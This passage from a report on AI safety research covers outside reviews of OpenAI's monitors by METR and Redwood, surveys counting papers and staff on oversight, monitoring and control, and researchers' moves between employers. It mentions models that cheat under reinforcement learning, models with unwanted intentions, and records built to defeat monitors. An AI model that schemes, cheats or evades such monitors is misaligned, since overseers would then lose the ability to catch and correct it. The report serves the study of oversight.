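METR had the most editorial freedom in the four-company report, but any participant could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Unlike a regulator with legal powers, a reviewer who depends on an invitation has this reason to be cautious.

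The Hugging Face investigation had a narrower scope. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the review the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them. The reviewers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

After a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects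 to deepen these relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Slack messages would matter most to a reviewer checking whether staff had noticed a problem and failed to act, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, which could show whether the summer's fixes work, but they have not settled its scope.

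## How papers and people are spread across the groups

Researchers have counted AI safety papers and staff in several ways, but seldom by both topic and employer. The results depend heavily on what they counted. One survey of company papers found none on AI control, while a later survey that included blog posts listed more work on control than on debate and weak-to-strong supervision combined.

### Eighty papers from three companies

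Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then used each paper's title and abstract to place it under the single approach it fitted best. They had drawn up eleven approaches from earlier research agendas and expert advice, and they found papers for nine. Five of the eleven bear on oversight or monitoring:

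| Approach | Papers | Share | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Includes debate and weak-to-strong supervision, but also ordinary RLHF |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Studies the internal activity that probes read |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Tests models for dangerous abilities and tendencies |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Includes lie detection and checks on the chain of thought |
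| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | AI control |

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the think tank IAPS, covers 80 papers in its corrected version, which Delaney and colleagues finished on 25 September 2024. The IAPS web page still gives 61 papers and eight approaches, because a fault in the code had left out relevant papers from the earlier version. The correction added no papers on control.

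The 39% overstates the companies' work on scalable oversight because it includes research on human feedback, much of which concerns answers that people can judge well. The zero for control is also less stark than it looks, because Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that described itself as control research. Redwood published it in 2023, and its first author did not work at any of the three companies. Delaney and colleagues also note that one of Redwood's safeguards closely resembled earlier methods in which models help people evaluate other models. So by July 2024 the companies had not taken up control as a research agenda, but they had studied some of the same techniques for other reasons.

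Delaney and colleagues left out the monitoring of models after release, so their figures include no separate share for monitoring and can't show whether the companies neglected it.

### Counting more widely

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 383 papers from five companies with 795 from six American universities, all on safety and reliability and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the analysis divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

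The universities published about twice as many of these papers as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any university in the sample. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, or errors in medicine and finance.

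The alignment category covers all training on human and AI feedback, so it is much broader than scalable oversight. The sample also ends in March 2025, the month OpenAI published its first results on chain-of-thought monitoring, so it misses most of the growth in that work. Neither this survey nor the one by Delaney and colleagues was designed to cover the UK institute, Redwood or METR.

Silva and Oduro counted the topics separately in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. The paper is mainly about how little safety research deals with racial harm, but they also sorted 2,182 safety papers by main topic. Scalable oversight had 113 papers (5.2%), monitoring 18 (0.8%) and control 2 (0.1%). Interpretability had 761. Another 124 papers were about safeguards, which may include filters and classifiers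 that other researchers would call monitoring.

Silva and Oduro did not sort the papers by employer. Conference papers are also a poor record of this field, since OpenAI described its internal monitors on its own website and the UK institute publishes much of its work as reports.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a different picture because it includes blog posts and preprints. It also estimates how many people worked full-time on most agendas, across all organisations:

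| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 |
| Monitoring concepts in a model's internal activity | 11 | 50–100 |
| Safeguards during use, such as classifiers | 6 | 100 or more |
| Debate | 6 | No estimate |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 4 | 2–20 |

These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each topic, used only public information and sometimes listed the same work twice. In one list, they credited Anthropic's paper on unsupervised elicitation to the wrong author. Several staffing ranges are too wide to rank the agendas by size.

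Despite that uncertainty, people working on control appear to have produced more listed outputs each than people working on safeguards. If 50 people worked on control and 100 on safeguards, the averages were 0.44 and 0.06, a roughly sevenfold difference. Any other figures in the two ranges would widen the gap. This is partly because Arb Research left out most work on misuse, which many safeguards are meant to prevent. Staff who build and run classifiers also have less reason to write papers about them, so a count of publications will make monitoring look smaller than it is.

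### Fifteen safety staff or two hundred

Counts of people by employer differ between sources even more than counts of papers do. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people were working full-time on technical safety in September 2025, at 68 organisations. The UK institute had 50 of them, Anthropic 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Redwood 10. Together, these six groups had 28% of the total.

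The estimates came mostly from the organisations' websites. One academic objected that they cover only people at organisations known for AI safety and leave out many university researchers who do the same work under another name. That omission matters for this report because university teams did most of the early experiments on debate.

Six months later, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) reached a far higher figure for the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she wrote that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, more than thirteen times the earlier estimate for that company.

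The two counts probably differ because they used different definitions, since OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired that many safety researchers in six months. Mentat points out that alignment research, test attacks on the company's own models, enforcement of rules for users and policy work are different jobs, and that Olson's method for deciding which ones to count is not public.

The boundary has since become harder to draw. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A researcher who improves the grading of coding agents could now reasonably count as either safety or ordinary research staff. The security engineers who answer alerts from OpenAI's monitors might not appear in either figure.

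### Products and reputation

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private, so Delaney and colleagues looked at incentives as well as publications. They asked what a company would gain from each approach in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. They left out the values of leaders and staff because they could not tell how these would affect research priorities.

Companies do much of their work on human feedback because it benefits them at once. RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend. Debate would need years of research before it was useful, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods they could use sooner. OpenAI's new graders for coding agents fit this prediction, but Google DeepMind's continued focus on debate does not.

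Control looked unattractive to companies in 2024. No planned regulation required it, and its only benefit to a product would be to let a company use a model it could not otherwise trust. Delaney and colleagues also suspected that companies would dislike the publicity, because control assumes that a model may have intentions its developer does not want. But they predicted that companies would do more of it if outside researchers showed it was promising.

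Redwood and the UK institute developed the monitoring methods, and the companies began applying them to their own agents in 2025 and 2026. The companies' incentives had probably changed too, because a company whose agents write its software and hold its passwords has an immediate commercial reason to watch them, whatever it thinks about scheming. Fear of bad publicity also deterred companies less than expected, since OpenAI has published reports of its own models' misbehaviour.

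### Access and computing power

According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies hold their models' usage records, safety incident reports and fine-tuning data. This best explains who runs monitors. Anthropic could measure how often its classifiers refused harmless requests during a month of real use, which a university could not have done. OpenAI could track monitorability through its own reinforcement learning runs for the same reason.

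A group needs private access to measure how a monitor performs on a company's real traffic, but not to invent one. The clearest example is Redwood, which developed control evaluations without a frontier model of its own. Work on probes doesn't always require special access either, because anyone can read the activations of an open model. Arb Research lists academic groups among the funders of that work. The UK institute has no product or customers, but several companies let it test their models, so it has compared how monitorable those models are.

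Computing power also only partly explains how the work is divided. Only a frontier developer could have supplied the range of models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. But when Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem in 2026, they used small open models, at a cost many university departments could afford.

Access to computing power doesn't fully explain how the research is divided. Google DeepMind has enormous computing resources, but one of the first published tests of training a model to debate came from NYU, which used a small open model. Large amounts of computing power matter most for questions about scale, such as whether more reinforcement learning makes a model harder to monitor.

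### Permission to publish and theoretical skill

Universities can usually publish whatever they find, while companies may withhold results that would help attackers or competitors. Strauss and colleagues say that company research is increasingly internal and that academic partnerships often require a company's approval before publication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind said permission to publish had become harder to get. That evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how many papers the company has held back.

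The same analysis shows how publishing habits can distort a count. It used a language model to classify the titles of research posts and papers from the three companies, and found that the share devoted to safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Another commented that none of the companies publishes most of its work on making frontier models more capable. Without that work in the total, the share of publications about safety is a poor measure of the share of effort that goes into it.

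Freedom to publish also doesn't predict who releases the most useful material on monitoring. OpenAI made most of its monitorability tests public, and Anthropic released a set of records designed to defeat monitors like its own. METR and Redwood are independent but could publish only a summary of their findings on OpenAI's monitors. Publication rules therefore affect what outsiders learn more than they affect who does the research.

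Theoretical skill plausibly explains why debate research became established at Google DeepMind and the UK institute. Debate's central results come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and both groups employ people who can prove them. But skill alone isn't enough, because universities employ most of the world's complexity theorists and still don't dominate the theory of debate. Their best-known contributions have been experiments with human judges. To attract more theorists, the institute had to define problems in terms they recognise and then offer money through the Alignment Project. A group also needs someone who wants to pursue the agenda, and several of those people have changed employers.

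### When researchers change employers

Jan Leike's move had the most visible effect. Delaney and colleagues note that after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, he announced he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. Arb Research lists him as head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, combining the Superalignment team's first research problem with its plan to automate alignment research.

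Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns, who also worked on OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong paper, have since published with Anthropic.

These departures only partly explain why OpenAI turned from weak-to-strong supervision to monitoring. Bowen Baker, another author of the 2023 paper, stayed at OpenAI and in 2025 led its study of reading a model's chain of thought to catch cheating. Models that reason in readable text had appeared by then, giving OpenAI's remaining researchers a new and practical problem.

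Debate research was less closely tied to one researcher's moves. Geoffrey Irving went from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to the UK institute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a review of safety cases, lists the debate safety case he co-wrote among the institute's work. Google DeepMind, where other researchers had taken up debate, kept its programme after he left, and one of them, Jonah Brown-Cohen, wrote the prover-estimator protocol with him. Arb Research does not include OpenAI, where the idea began, among the groups it lists for debate.

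Samuel Bowman moved gradually from NYU to Anthropic. The 2025 staffing analysis lists his NYU Alignment Research Group as active from 2022 to 2024, with five members, but he was already lead author on Anthropic's sandwiching study in 2022. By 2025, according to Arb Research, he led Anthropic's alignment evaluations team. His focus had shifted from helping people supervise a model to finding out how a finished model behaves.

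Tomek Korbak moved from the UK government's institute to OpenAI, a company that the institute tests. Arb Research names him as lead author of a 2025 sketch of a safety case for AI control, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists as the UK institute's work. He was still at the institute when he co-led the joint paper on monitorability that July. In an online profile, he now describes his job at OpenAI as monitoring agents. Having worked on what a safety case would have to show about a monitor, he now works on monitors inside a company, with the kind of access that outside researchers have to negotiate.

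Other researchers have moved from oversight to monitoring without joining a frontier company. David Rein helped train a model to debate at NYU in 2024, then tested the internal monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI for METR. These moves have generally been towards the companies, however. When an experienced researcher joins one, its monitoring may improve, but fewer people are left who can check that monitoring from outside, and there were already few.
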